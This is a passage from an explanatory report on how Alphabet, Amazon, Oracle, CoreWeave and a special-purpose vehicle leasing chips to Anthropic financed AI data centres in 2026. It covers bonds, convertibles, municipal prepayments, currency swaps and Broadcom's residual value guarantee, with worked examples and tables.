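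As with Alphabet's share sale, Alphabet and Amazon did not reserve the bond money for data centres, and could also use it to repay debt. IFR linked Amazon's March bond sale partly to the company's plan to invest up to $50bn in OpenAI. OpenAI is a major customer of Amazon's cloud business, so some of the bondholders' money could come back to Amazon as revenue.

### The 100-year bond

Alphabet's sterling sale included £1bn of bonds that pay 6.125% a year and mature in 2126, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026). Kitco's *Banks get creative and look further afield as AI-fueled debt soars* (2026) reported that no technology company had sold a 100-year bond since 1997.

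The final repayment hardly matters to the buyer, because at a discount rate of 6.125%, £1bn due in 100 years is worth about £2.6m today. Interest from the first 50 years accounts for about 95% of the bond's value, so Alphabet's solvency over the next several decades matters far more to the buyer than its solvency in the 2100s. A rise in interest rates is a more immediate risk. If investors demanded a yield of 7.125%, the bond's price would fall by about 14%.

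British pension funds and insurers buy long bonds because they must make payments far into the future. Investors bid £5.75bn for the £1bn on offer, according to Gulf Times' *Alphabet seeks $9.4bn from pound, Swiss franc bond sales*. Alex Ralph, a bond fund manager at Nedgroup Investments, told the paper that such long loans were hard to justify for most companies, especially in a changing industry. He added that 100-year bonds often appear at the top of a market, a warning more about investors' mood than about Alphabet's ability to pay.

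### Borrowing through California's municipal market

American states, cities and public utilities sell municipal bonds, and investors usually pay no federal income tax on the interest. An investor taxed at 40% keeps 3% from an ordinary bond that yields 5%, the same as from a tax-free bond that yields 3%. Public bodies can therefore borrow at lower rates, and a structure called an energy prepayment lets a private company share the benefit.

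In June, a California public authority sold bonds to pay in advance for electricity for Pioneer Community Energy, a local power supplier. A Goldman Sachs subsidiary then lent Alphabet $1.2bn in return for fixed monthly payments, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $1.2 Billion Municipal Energy Prepay Transaction* (2026). Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman brings Google prepaid energy after equity deal* (2026) reports that in such deals the borrower's payments support the delivery of discounted power, and the borrower can spend the loan as it likes.

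Pioneer receives the electricity, and the loan is not tied to any data centre, according to Debtwire's *Muni appetite could broaden energy prepay use amid hyperscaler data center boom*. The Journal, however, described the deal, then planned at $1bn, as energy financing for Alphabet.

Investors ordered more than $10bn of the bonds. The bonds were attractive because their spread was about 91 basis points, compared with 20 to 25 for a typical ten-year municipal bond with a similar rating. The structure can still be cheap for the company. Realty Income, a property group, told Bloomberg that its own prepayment deal in March cost 10 to 15 basis points less than its usual borrowing.

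An official at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, has questioned whether public issuers know enough to judge how such deals split the benefits. The market is also too small to pay for much of the buildout. Alphabet planned to spend $2bn about every four days. Jeff Timlin, a portfolio manager at Sage Advisory, told Debtwire that the market could take another $1bn from the company, but that going much beyond a total of $2bn would be far harder.

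### Why borrow abroad?

Alphabet and Amazon could have sold more bonds in dollars. Teddy Hodgson, who co-heads investment-grade debt sales at Morgan Stanley, told Bloomberg that none of the companies had exhausted the US market, but that they might saturate it if they sold only there. Technology companies accounted for nearly 40% of high-grade US bond sales by non-financial companies in 2026, according to Barclays.

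Most bond funds limit how much they lend to any one borrower. A $10bn fund with a 2% limit can hold at most $200m of Alphabet's bonds, however high the spread. Some buyers of the California bonds may already have reached their limits for Alphabet, according to Timlin. A fund's limit often covers all currencies, so selling in euros helps only if it brings in investors who own few of the company's dollar bonds.

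Europe had many such investors. Technology made up less than 5% of the main euro, sterling and Swiss franc corporate bond indices in May, Bloomberg reported. European pension funds and insurers bought hyperscalers' bonds as long-dated, high-quality assets, according to *Big tech, big debt* (Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues, 2026), an article on the European Central Bank's blog. Canada's main bond index began including foreign companies in 2025, so funds that follow it had to consider Amazon's bonds, Transport Topics reported. Canadian investors also needed somewhere to put the more than C$20bn of interest they were due in early June.

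Interest rates were also lower in most of these markets. Alphabet's bonds show by how much, although it sold some in February and others in May. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in €9 Billion Offering and Inaugural C$8.5 Billion Offering* (2026) gives the rates on the euro and Canadian dollar bonds, and its *Alphabet in Inaugural ¥576.5 Billion Offering* (2026) gives those on the yen bonds.

| Currency | Month of sale | Shorter bond | Longer bond |
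|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | February | 3.70% (due 2029) | 4.80% (due 2036) |
| Pound | February | 4.13% (due 2029) | 5.50% (due 2041) |
| Swiss franc | February | 0.43% (due 2029) | 1.25% (due 2036) |
| Euro | May | 3.20% (due 2030) | 3.63% (due 2034) |
| Canadian dollar | May | 3.65% (due 2031) | 4.35% (due 2036) |
| Yen | May | 1.97% (due 2029) | 3.19% (due 2036) |

Demand for very long bonds probably explains the sterling sale. Low rates cannot explain it, because borrowing for three years cost more in sterling than in dollars.

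Borrowing abroad at low rates also carries currency risk. Alphabet pays about 3.5 percentage points less interest a year on its Swiss franc bonds than on its dollar bonds due in 2036. If it converted the francs into dollars, it would still have to repay francs, so a rise in the franc of about 3.5% a year against the dollar would erase the saving.

A currency swap removes that risk. Suppose a company raises €10bn and needs dollars. It gives the euros to a bank, receives dollars, and agrees to exchange the same amounts back when the bond matures. Until then, the bank pays the company the euro interest due on the bond, and the company pays the bank interest in dollars, so the company ends up paying dollar rates. It gains only if European investors accept a lower spread than American ones, by more than the swap costs. A net gain of five basis points on €10bn would save about $6m a year.

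Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI* (2026) reported that technology companies could save money by selling bonds in euros and swapping into dollars, and attributed the saving to lower interest rates. That explanation is weak because the swap removes most of the rate difference. The article also quotes Sven Wagner, a Swiss bond manager, who found that Amazon's Swiss franc spreads were similar to those in euros and "clearly above" those in dollars.

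Giulio Baratta of BNP Paribas, which helped lead bond sales for Alphabet and Amazon, said in Reuters' *AI debt sales reshape global corporate bond markets* (2026) that the companies mostly kept the money in the currency they had raised. They could spend it on local operations and pay the interest from local income. Baratta's account is probably closer to the truth, since his bank worked on the sales.

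Paying a higher spread abroad can make sense if it keeps the dollar spread down. If Amazon had sold all $53.8bn of its March bonds in dollars, and the extra supply had raised the spread on the whole amount by five basis points, it would have paid about $27m more a year. Paying ten basis points more on the euro part alone would have cost about $17m a year.

By the start of June, the hyperscalers had raised 30% of their bond funding for the year in currencies other than the dollar, twice the earlier share, according to Bank of America figures reported by Reuters. But smaller markets run short of buyers sooner. Amazon's Canadian sale drew orders for about twice the bonds on offer, compared with 3.4 times for its dollar sale in March. Spreads on other Canadian corporate bonds rose by up to three basis points afterwards. In the euro area, Duquerroy and colleagues found that demand for local companies'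 bonds held up, although some companies reportedly avoided selling on the same days as the hyperscalers.

### Why buyers accepted low spreads in June

On 15 June, the average US investment-grade bond yielded 73 basis points more than Treasuries, according to Convex's *Investment-Grade Credit Spread Today* (2026). Charles Schwab, a brokerage, wrote that the spread had not been so low since 1998.

Many buyers looked at the total yield instead. Lawrence Gillum pointed out in LPL Financial's *Navigating Tight Spreads and Big Themes* that spreads of about 71 basis points came with total yields above 5%, among the highest since 2001. Most of that income came from high government bond yields. An insurer that needs to earn 5% to meet its obligations can do so with corporate bonds, and may care little how much of that comes from the spread.

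Kitco's *US credit markets defy war risks cash drives rally* (2026) reported in May that investors also had cash to invest, and that company earnings and credit ratings were holding up. Some investors trusted large companies more than governments. Robert Tipp, chief investment strategist at the asset manager PGIM Fixed Income, told Transport Topics in March that companies had a clearer interest than governments in protecting their credit quality.

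Schwab argued that the spread was too small to justify the extra risk. Buyers of Alphabet's ten-year dollar bond earned 0.63 percentage points a year more than on Treasuries, but a rise of about eight basis points in its spread would cut its price by roughly 0.63%, cancelling a year's extra income. For the 30-year bond, a rise of about six basis points would be enough. An insurer that holds the bond until it matures can ignore such a fall, but a fund may have to sell at the lower price if its clients withdraw their money.

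In early June, the ten-year bonds of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had lower spreads than the average investment-grade bond, while Meta's spread was slightly above the average, Goldfarb reported. Microsoft had sold its bonds before the rush. High credit ratings explain much of the gap for the three companies below the average. S&P rated Alphabet AA+ and Amazon AA, near the top of the scale, and the average includes many weaker borrowers.

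Although the hyperscalers' spreads were below the average, Jordan Chalfin, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, told Goldfarb that they generally reflected the risk of building too much. Technology companies' bonds had also returned less than the overall investment-grade market by mid-May, according to Bloomberg. On 7 July, Amazon had to offer 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on its longest bonds to sell another $25bn, according to Fortune's *Amazon's $25 billion surprise bond sale dangled extra yield to lure in* (2026).

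## How did Oracle, CoreWeave and other riskier companies raise money?

Oracle and CoreWeave build data centres for some of the same customers as Amazon and Alphabet, but have much less profit to borrow against. Oracle, best known for its database software, kept its investment-grade rating but paid more for each new loan and had to sell a lot of shares. CoreWeave, a younger company that rents out Nvidia chips, has a high-yield rating and borrowed mostly against its customers' promises to pay.

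### Oracle's February plan

On 1 February, Oracle (2026) announced that it would raise $45bn to $50bn in calendar 2026, about half from shares and half from a single bond sale. It did not expect to sell any more bonds that year.

Oracle was trying to calm investors, who feared that it was taking on too much debt to build data centres for OpenAI and others, years before the buildings would bring in revenue. Its share price had fallen 60% since September, according to IFR's *US$50bn funding blitz shows Oracle's market access* (2026). Oracle already had large debts from the 2010s, when it borrowed to buy other companies and its own shares.

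Investors placed more than $125bn of orders for Oracle's $25bn of bonds, at the time the most for any corporate bond sale. Oracle still paid a spread of 145 basis points on its ten-year bonds, compared with 63 for Alphabet's a week later. If the gap were the same on all $25bn, Oracle would pay about $205m a year in extra interest.

Oracle also sold $5bn of mandatory convertible preferred stock. It pays a 6.5% dividend, and holders benefit from a rise in Oracle's share price only after the first 25%, according to IFR's *Oracle takes bottom-up approach to funding 2026 capex* (2026). Oracle planned to raise the rest of its equity, up to $20bn, through an at-the-market programme. Alphabet got almost the same terms on its preferred stock in June, with a 6.25% dividend.

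Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026) reported that Oracle's shares fell 2.5% on the first trading day after it announced the funding plan. The plan may not have been the main cause, because the Wall Street Journal had just reported that Nvidia might retreat from a plan to invest $100bn in OpenAI. Oracle responded that it was confident OpenAI could raise money and meet its commitments.

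### The June results and the plan for fiscal 2027

Oracle (2026) reported on 10 June that its operations generated $32.0bn of cash in fiscal 2026, which ended on 31 May, and that its free cash flow was minus $23.7bn. It raised $43bn of debt and $5bn of equity that year. The equity total equals the amount raised from the February preferred stock, so Oracle probably sold little or nothing through the at-the-market programme.

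Customers had signed contracts with Oracle for $638bn of future revenue, more than nine times its revenue for the year. To fulfil these contracts, Oracle planned capital expenditure of up to $95bn in fiscal 2027, compared with $55.7bn the year before, according to Outlook Business. Its shares fell 8.9% in after-hours trading.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Oracle expected to pay about $70bn of this itself. Customers' prepayments and timing differences would account for the other $20bn to $25bn. Some customers paid Oracle in advance for chips, and others bought the chips and supplied them to Oracle. These arrangements covered $75bn of hardware in its large AI contracts and reduced the amount Oracle had to raise from investors.

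Oracle still planned to raise about $40bn in fiscal 2027, including the $20bn at-the-market programme. It also broadened its February promise, and now expected to issue no more debt of any kind in calendar 2026.

Oracle (2026) announced that it had sold the full $20bn of shares by the end of August. Its share count rose from 2,880m on 12 June (Oracle, *Annual Report on Form 10-K*, 2026) to 3,024m. If the programme accounts for nearly all of the increase, Oracle received about $139 a share.

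### Did Oracle keep its promise?

Oracle broke the promise on 2 November, when it sold $10bn of bonds. It sold $10bn of shares on the same day.

Five days before it announced the November sales, Oracle told investors that it would raise no more than $20bn through fiscal 2030, split evenly between shares and debt. Its shares rose 10.7% that day to $144.54 (Ehsan, 2026, *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit*). The November sales reached that limit, and the shares closed at $119.22 on the day Oracle announced them.

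The timing was more surprising than the amount. The $20bn from the at-the-market programme and the $20bn raised in November add up to the $40bn that Oracle had announced in June. But to keep its promise on debt, Oracle would have had to wait until January to borrow. It raised about $70bn in calendar 2026, at least $20bn more than it had planned in February.

The new bonds were also much more expensive than February's:

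| Repayment due | Amount sold in November | Interest rate | Spread in November | Spread in February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $2.0bn | 7.00% | 240 basis points | 95 |
| 2031 | $1.75bn | 7.45% | 275 | 115 |
| 2033 | $2.25bn | 7.85% | 305 | 130 |
| 2037 (2036 in February) | $2.5bn | 8.00% | 310 | 145 |
| 2046 | $1.5bn | 8.65% | 335 | 170 |

The higher spreads cost Oracle about $162m more a year on $10bn of debt. The banks first proposed a spread of about 360 basis points on the longest bonds, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建"补血* (2026). Orders were strong enough for them to cut that spread a little.

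Investors who bought Oracle's bonds in February did badly. The bonds due in 2046 pay 6.55%, and their price would have to fall by about a fifth to give a new buyer a yield of 8.65%.

Oracle's share sales also diluted its existing shareholders. It sold 86.2m shares at $116 each, 11.2% below the last closing price before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). Together with the summer's sales, this increased the number of shares by about 8% in less than five months. An investor who owned 1% of Oracle in June owned about 0.93% by November, before any conversion of the preferred stock. Alphabet's whole programme would dilute its shareholders by little more than 2%.

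Some investors were relieved that the fundraising was over. Oracle's shares rose about 6% the next day, according to Moadel (2026) in *Oracle Rallies 6% as $20 Billion Stock and Bond Sale*. Oracle's finance chief, Hilary Maxson, called the $20bn the last money needed for this round of investment, and the rating agency Fitch did not expect the company to raise much more.

Oracle has left itself no room for delays or higher costs. Its borrowing limit, which runs to May 2030, doesn't count the refinancing of old debt, and the company is also relying on credit from suppliers and advance payments from customers. Oracle dropped an earlier commitment on borrowing within nine months, so it can't expect lenders to rely heavily on this one.

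### Why Oracle's bonds traded like high-yield debt

In early June, Oracle's bonds already traded at spreads in line with the best high-yield debt, a month before S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. Spreads can move before ratings because they change whenever investors trade, while agencies revise ratings only from time to time.

S&P had underestimated how much Oracle needed to invest. It now expected Oracle's free cash flow to be about minus $42bn in fiscal 2027, a shortfall nearly twice its previous forecast, according to *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026). S&P also estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's $638bn of contracted revenue. If OpenAI paid late or paid less than agreed, Oracle would still owe its landlords and equipment suppliers in full.

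S&P agreed that Oracle's finances were not investment grade at the time. It kept the rating because it expected the AI contracts to produce cash from their third year and was giving Oracle time to prove this, according to *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* (Koharki, 2026). S&P could lower the rating again if debt grows faster than earnings or if free cash flow is not positive in fiscal 2028. Oracle aims for positive free cash flow only in the second half of that year, so it could meet its own target and still miss S&P's.

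Koharki, an accounting professor, argued that the forecasts behind the rating are inconsistent. S&P expects Oracle's debt to rise by 412% between 2022 and 2028 but its interest costs to rise by only 271%, which implies that its average interest rate will fall by more than a quarter. Accounting rules may explain part of the gap, since companies can add interest on unfinished buildings to the buildings' cost instead of reporting it as an expense. November's interest rates of 7% to 8.65% still make the forecast harder to believe.

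Oracle's operating income in fiscal 2026 was $20.6bn, about 4.5 times its interest expense, so it is not close to missing an interest payment. Lenders are worried about later years, when Oracle will have to repay or refinance debt that paid for data centres whose main tenant is losing money.

Oracle's large amount of debt is a separate problem. It had $117bn of bonds in Bloomberg's main US corporate bond index in July, more than any other non-financial company except Amazon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*), so many funds already owned as much as they wanted. If Oracle lost its investment-grade status, some funds would have to sell, and its bonds would equal about 8% of the $1.5tn high-yield market. That loss is not imminent, because Moody's and Fitch both rate Oracle one step higher than S&P does and the main indices combine the three ratings. But investors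 who fear forced selling already want a higher yield for the risk.

The price of credit default swaps shows how much the fear grew. These swaps work like insurance, with the buyer paying a yearly fee and the seller covering the loss if the borrower defaults. Protection on Oracle's debt cost less than 0.6% a year in November 2025 and about 3% on 12 November 2026, according to *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a critical analysis of the company. By 25 November it cost a record 3.77%, according to *Credit Markets Brand Oracle (NYSE* (Scott, 2026). At that rate, insuring $10m of Oracle's debt for a year cost $377,000.

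If lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, which is the usual assumption, a fee of 3.77% implies about a 27% chance of default within five years. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of protection want a profit for taking the risk, and some buyers may be using Oracle's swaps to bet against the AI buildout in general.

### How CoreWeave borrowed against its customers

CoreWeave depends on outside money far more than Oracle does. It spent $7.7bn on property and equipment in the first quarter of 2026. *CoreWeave Launches $3.5B Dollar- and Euro-Denominated Senior Notes Due 2032* reports that the company had $2.2bn of cash and $25.1bn of debt at the end of March.

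Bond investors were wary of these riskier companies in 2025, because technology companies had rarely borrowed much and many of the data centres meant to earn the money for repayment had not been built. That changed within a few weeks in the spring of 2026, according to The Information, a technology news site.

On 9 April, CoreWeave announced that Meta would buy another $21bn of computing capacity, on top of an earlier $14bn deal. CoreWeave began selling bonds on the strength of that contract, and investors ordered so many that it increased the sales by $1bn. The next day it announced Anthropic as a new customer. A week later it sold another $1bn of bonds without the usual investor meetings.

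| 2026 | What CoreWeave sold | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Shares, to Nvidia | $2bn | $87.20 a share |
| March | Loan backed by chips and one customer's contract | $8.5bn | about 5.9% on the fixed-rate part |
| April | Bonds due 2031 | $1.75bn | 9.75% |
| April | Convertible bonds | $3.5bn | low interest, possible dilution |
| April | Investment by the trading firm Jane Street | $1bn | a stake in CoreWeave |
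| April | More of the bonds due 2031 | $1bn | about 9.3% |
| May | Loan backed by chips and two customers' contracts | $3.1bn | 4.5 points over the benchmark rate |
| June | Dollar bonds due 2032 | $1.25bn | 9.625% |
| June | Euro bonds due 2032 | €2bn ($2.3bn) | 8.5% |

These deals total about $24bn, although that counts the loans at their full limits, which CoreWeave can draw on in stages. The second batch of April bonds cost CoreWeave less than the first because investors paid 102% of face value, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on CoreWeave's US$1 Billion Senior Notes Offering* (2026).

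CoreWeave's customers agree to pay whether or not they use the capacity, and they usually pay part of the price in advance. Such contracts produced 98% of its revenue in the first quarter. They help CoreWeave borrow because lenders can look at the customer's ability to pay as well as CoreWeave's.

CoreWeave's two chip-backed loans show how much customers' credit ratings matter to the cost of borrowing. *The Price of the Seat*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, compares the company's filings on them. Moody's rated the March loan A3, six steps above its rating of CoreWeave itself and two above its rating of Oracle. CoreWeave did not name the customer, but the loan's rating implies that the customer is investment grade. Moody's gave the May loan a high-yield rating, Ba2, because neither of the two customers behind it had an investment-grade rating. The variable-rate part of the March loan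 cost 2.25 percentage points over the benchmark rate and the May loan cost 4.5 points over, a difference of $22.5m a year on every $1bn borrowed. The loans also differed in structure, so the customers may not explain the whole gap.

Meta is profitable and has a high credit rating, so it could lower CoreWeave's borrowing costs directly. Anthropic, a younger company without such a record, probably helped more by making CoreWeave less dependent on a few customers. One customer provided about 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2025, while the top two together provided about 65% a year later.

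### Convertible bonds

Holders of CoreWeave's $3.5bn of convertible bonds can choose between shares and repayment in cash, unlike holders of the mandatory convertibles that Alphabet and Oracle sold.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and it sells a $1,000 bond that converts into eight shares. Converting pays off only if the share price rises above $125. At $150, the eight shares are worth $1,200, so the holder converts. At $80, they are worth $640, so the holder takes the $1,000 instead, an option a mandatory convertible doesn't offer.

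Investors accept a lower interest rate in return for the option to convert their bonds into shares. CoreWeave's debt cost an average of 9.1% a year at the end of March, or 9.9% excluding its convertible bonds. If the company's shares do badly, it has to repay the bonds in cash just when other lenders may be unwilling to help. High-yield companies with volatile share prices often use convertibles anyway, because volatility makes the option to convert more valuable.

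### CoreWeave's June bonds in Europe

On 11 June, CoreWeave sold €2bn of high-yield euro bonds, the first by an American AI infrastructure company, according to Gonzalez, Ruckin and Freitas (2026) in *CoreWeave AI Funding Goes Global With Euro Junk-Bond Deal*. Investors placed orders for more than €7bn. European high-yield funds had few other ways to lend to the AI buildout, one of which was an €800m bond that PolarDC, a Norwegian data-centre company, had sold in May.

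CoreWeave (2026) announced that it sold the euro and dollar bonds at face value and that both mature on 15 July 2032. Some of its subsidiaries guarantee the bonds, but no chips or buildings serve as collateral. If CoreWeave failed, lenders with claims on its chips would be repaid from those chips before the bondholders. The company could use the money for general purposes, including capital expenditure and repaying older debt. It received the money on 18 June, according to *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on €2 Billion Euro Notes* (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026).

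The euro bonds cost 1.125 percentage points less than the dollar bonds, which saves about €22m a year. Much of the difference reflects lower interest rates in the euro area, and the euro bonds carry the same currency risk as Alphabet's foreign bonds.

All of CoreWeave's debt falls due by 2032. The company assumes its chips will last six years, but Nvidia releases a new generation every year. If older chips earn less than expected, CoreWeave will have to refinance while its collateral is losing value.

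By late November, protection against a CoreWeave default cost 13.14% a year, which Scott translated into a 68% chance of default within five years. That estimate probably overstates the risk, for the same reasons that Oracle's does. But the cost of protection suggests that a new five-year unsecured bond would have had to yield around 18%, nearly twice what CoreWeave paid in June, if investors would have bought one at all.

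### Data-centre developers and Super Micro

Developers build data centres and rent them to cloud and AI companies. Many developers have little income until a building opens, so they sell high-yield bonds backed by future rent. The developer first signs a long lease with a tenant, and if the tenant's credit is weak, a stronger company may guarantee the rent. The bond money pays for construction, and the rent pays the interest once the tenant moves in. Until then, bondholders bear the risk that the building is late or costs too much.

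TeraWulf's project in Hawesville, Kentucky, has this kind of support. Anthropic signed a 20-year lease worth about $19bn, or roughly $950m a year, and TeraWulf said it expected an unnamed investment-grade company to support the payments. Alphabet has given guarantees for other data centres. It could have to pay up to $28.4bn on them but valued that obligation at only $339m, which implies it thinks large losses are unlikely.

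Janus Henderson, an asset manager, estimated that AI-related debt grew from 0.8% of the high-yield market at the start of 2026 to 2.3% in April, or from about $12bn to $35bn. Once these bonds became a noticeable part of the market, a fund manager who avoided them risked falling behind competitors. Investment-grade funds also bought data-centre debt because it paid one or two percentage points more than the bonds of the technology companies that backed the projects. Fund managers could buy for either reason without studying whether a particular data centre would make money.

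Demand was weaker for loans to projects that relied on Oracle. In February, banks were struggling to sell $38bn of loans for two of its data centres, in Texas and Wisconsin. In November, an $18bn loan for another in New Mexico traded at about 90 cents on the dollar, Dubitsky wrote.

Super Micro, a server maker, probably needed the $7bn from its planned share sale to pay for chips before its customers paid for the finished machines. For example, a company that buys $100m of chips a day and waits 70 days for payment has $7bn tied up at any time, and the sum grows with its orders. The cash returns within months if customers pay, whereas a data centre takes years to earn back its cost. Super Micro's shares still fell after the announcement because existing shareholders faced immediate dilution.

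SoftBank, a Japanese investment group with a high-yield rating, tried to borrow $10bn against its OpenAI shares, which had no daily market price. According to capefearadvisors, lenders hesitated, SoftBank cut the target by 40%, and the talks stalled in June. The talks resumed only after SoftBank offered to guarantee the loan itself.

### What each company paid

| Borrower | Sold in 2026 | Due | Interest rate | Who or what lenders relied on |
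|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | February | 2036 | 4.80% | Alphabet, rated AA+ |
| CoreWeave | March | 2032 | about 5.9% | Chips and the contract of a strong customer |
| Oracle | February | 2046 | 6.55% | Oracle, rated BBB |
| Oracle | November | 2037 | 8.00% | Oracle, rated BBB- |
| CoreWeave | June | 2032 | 9.625% | CoreWeave, with a high-yield rating |

The dates and maturities differ, so small gaps in the table mean little, but these differences are less likely to explain the large ones. CoreWeave paid nearly four percentage points more when it borrowed on its own credit in June than when it borrowed with collateral and a strong customer in March. Oracle's ten-year borrowing cost rose more than CoreWeave's best loan would suggest for an investment-grade company, and by November Oracle was paying two percentage points more than CoreWeave had on that loan.

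## How did lenders pay for Anthropic's chips through a separate company?

In June 2026 Anthropic arranged to lease about $35bn of AI chips from a separate company, which borrowed the money to buy them and repays its lenders from the rent. CoreWeave had also borrowed against chips and customers' contracts, but this deal was about four times the size of CoreWeave's largest loan. Broadcom, the chip company supplying the equipment, also promised to cover most of the lenders' possible losses.

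Apollo and Blackstone, two large investment groups, led the lending. Apollo (2026) called the deal "the largest private financing ever executed". Broadcom (2026) announced it as the first on a platform that would finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for Anthropic, OpenAI and others through 2028. Anthropic's chips account for a little over one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

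### How the deal works

The separate company is a special-purpose vehicle, which exists only to own particular assets and borrow against them. Atlas SP Partners, a structured-finance business that belongs to Apollo, created the vehicle and owns it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives most of the steps:

1. Anthropic commits to lease racks of chips for five years. The chips are TPUs, which Google and Broadcom develop together.
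2. The vehicle sells notes to banks, insurers and funds, which promise to supply the money when the vehicle needs it.
3. The vehicle draws the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and uses it to buy them. Epoch AI expected it to have spent about $24bn by the summer of 2027.
4. The racks go into data centres that Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents from developers and supplies to Anthropic.
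5. Anthropic pays rent to the vehicle, which uses it to pay interest and repay the notes over five years.
6. If Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle can sell the racks to repay its lenders.

Lenders like this arrangement because the vehicle owns the chips, so Anthropic's other creditors would have no claim on the chips if Anthropic went bankrupt. But the lenders depend on the vehicle for repayment, and it has no other business.

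Drawing the money in stages saves the vehicle interest, but lenders have to keep cash ready. If an investor commits $100m and the vehicle draws it evenly over a year, the investor earns interest on an average of only $50m that year. 张's *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？* reports that some investors turned the deal down for this reason. Some bidders also had to decide without seeing Anthropic's accounts, and they couldn't use its bonds to gauge what other lenders thought of its credit because it had never sold any.

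### Who provided the money

| Layer | Amount | Return | Investors | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior notes, A1 | $6bn | 1 percentage point above Treasuries | Banks | Yes |
| Senior notes, A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | Insurers and other institutions | Yes |
| Junior notes, B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | Investors willing to take more risk | No |
| Equity | $0.8bn | Whatever is left | Atlas SP | No |
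| Total | $35.3bn | | | |

The notes total $34.5bn, or $35.3bn with the equity. Both figures round to the $35bn in the headlines. Some earlier reports gave $36bn because the plan then included $25bn of A2 notes, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* shows.

Reports also disagree about the junior notes. Quartz (2026) reported that investors paid full face value, while 鲍 gave a price of 98 to 99 cents on the dollar. The lower price would have cost the vehicle $45m to $90m, a small amount for a deal of this size.

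Apollo kept a large part of the risk. Other investors took only about half of the debt, according to Quartz, and Athene, Apollo's insurance company, bought some of the A2 notes.

The junior lenders earn 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. On $24bn, that difference is $660m a year before any repayments. Epoch AI treated the gap as the most that Broadcom's support could be worth to investors, because the A2 lenders are also repaid first. Epoch AI also noted that the junior lenders were willing to rely on Anthropic and the chips alone. But they supplied only 13% of the debt, so the deal is much better evidence of lenders' trust in Broadcom than in Anthropic.

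### Broadcom's promise to the senior lenders

Broadcom gave the vehicle a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if an asset sells for less than an agreed amount. Broadcom pays only if Anthropic stops paying rent and the chips sell for less than the vehicle owes its senior lenders.

Suppose Anthropic stops paying while the vehicle owes $30bn to senior lenders and $4.5bn to junior lenders, and the chips sell for $18bn. The senior lenders receive all $18bn, and Broadcom pays them the missing $12bn. Without Broadcom's promise, they would lose 40% of their money. The junior lenders lose their $4.5bn, and Atlas SP loses the $0.8bn it invested.

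At higher prices the junior lenders and Atlas SP bear the whole loss:

| Chips sell for | Senior lenders lose | Broadcom pays | Junior lenders lose | Atlas SP loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35bn | nothing | nothing | nothing | $0.3bn |
| $32bn | nothing | nothing | $2.5bn | $0.8bn |
| $18bn | nothing | $12bn | $4.5bn | $0.8bn |

The example leaves out unpaid interest and the cost of the sale. It also assumes slightly more senior debt than Broadcom expects to support at any one time. In its quarterly filing, Broadcom put its maximum exposure at $29bn, probably because Anthropic will have repaid some of the debt before the last racks arrive. Broadcom could also take over the lease instead of letting the vehicle sell the chips, which would make sense if another AI company wanted to rent them.

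Broadcom's risk depends on whether the debt shrinks faster than the chips lose value. The table below assumes the vehicle spends $35bn on chips, draws all the money on the first day and repays the $30bn of senior debt in equal yearly payments at 5.75% interest.

| End of year | Senior debt left | Chips, if they lose value evenly over six years | Chips, if they lose 40% of their value each year | Broadcom pays in the 40% case |
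|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25bn | $29bn | $21bn | $4bn |
| 2 | $19bn | $23bn | $13bn | $6bn |
| 3 | $13bn | $18bn | $8bn | $5bn |
| 4 | $7bn | $12bn | $5bn | $2bn |

Broadcom never has to pay if the chips lose value evenly over six years, the working life CoreWeave assumes for its own chips. If they lose 40% a year, Broadcom pays at most about $6bn. The $12bn loss in the earlier example is therefore a severe case, in which the chips lose almost half their value before Anthropic has repaid any senior debt.

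A severe case is still possible, because Anthropic would be most likely to stop paying when demand for AI was weak. The vehicle would then have to sell over a gigawatt's worth of chips when few companies wanted more. TPUs would probably also attract fewer buyers than Nvidia's chips, which many more companies use.

### Can Broadcom afford the guarantee?

Broadcom (2026) reported free cash flow of $13.7bn for the three months to 2 August, so a $12bn payment would use less than three months of free cash flow at that rate. It had $66.7bn of debt and $19.6bn of cash at the start of May. S&P judged the guarantee mildly negative for Broadcom's credit, according to 张.

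Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was still cautious about such guarantees in March, according to a person who had spoken to the company's executives. Competition with Nvidia probably changed his mind. Nvidia was already using its own money to help customers buy its chips, and Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, thought Broadcom had to follow.

The guarantees have grown since June. On 26 October, Blackstone and three banks agreed to provide another $63bn to buy Broadcom equipment for Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new special-purpose vehicle and the same kind of guarantee for the lenders who are repaid first. Broadcom did not say how much of the $63bn those lenders are providing. If it is about 85%, as in June, the two guarantees together could reach about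 $83bn, or 18 months of Broadcom's free cash flow at the August quarter's rate. The peak should be lower, since Anthropic will be repaying the June debt while the new chips arrive.

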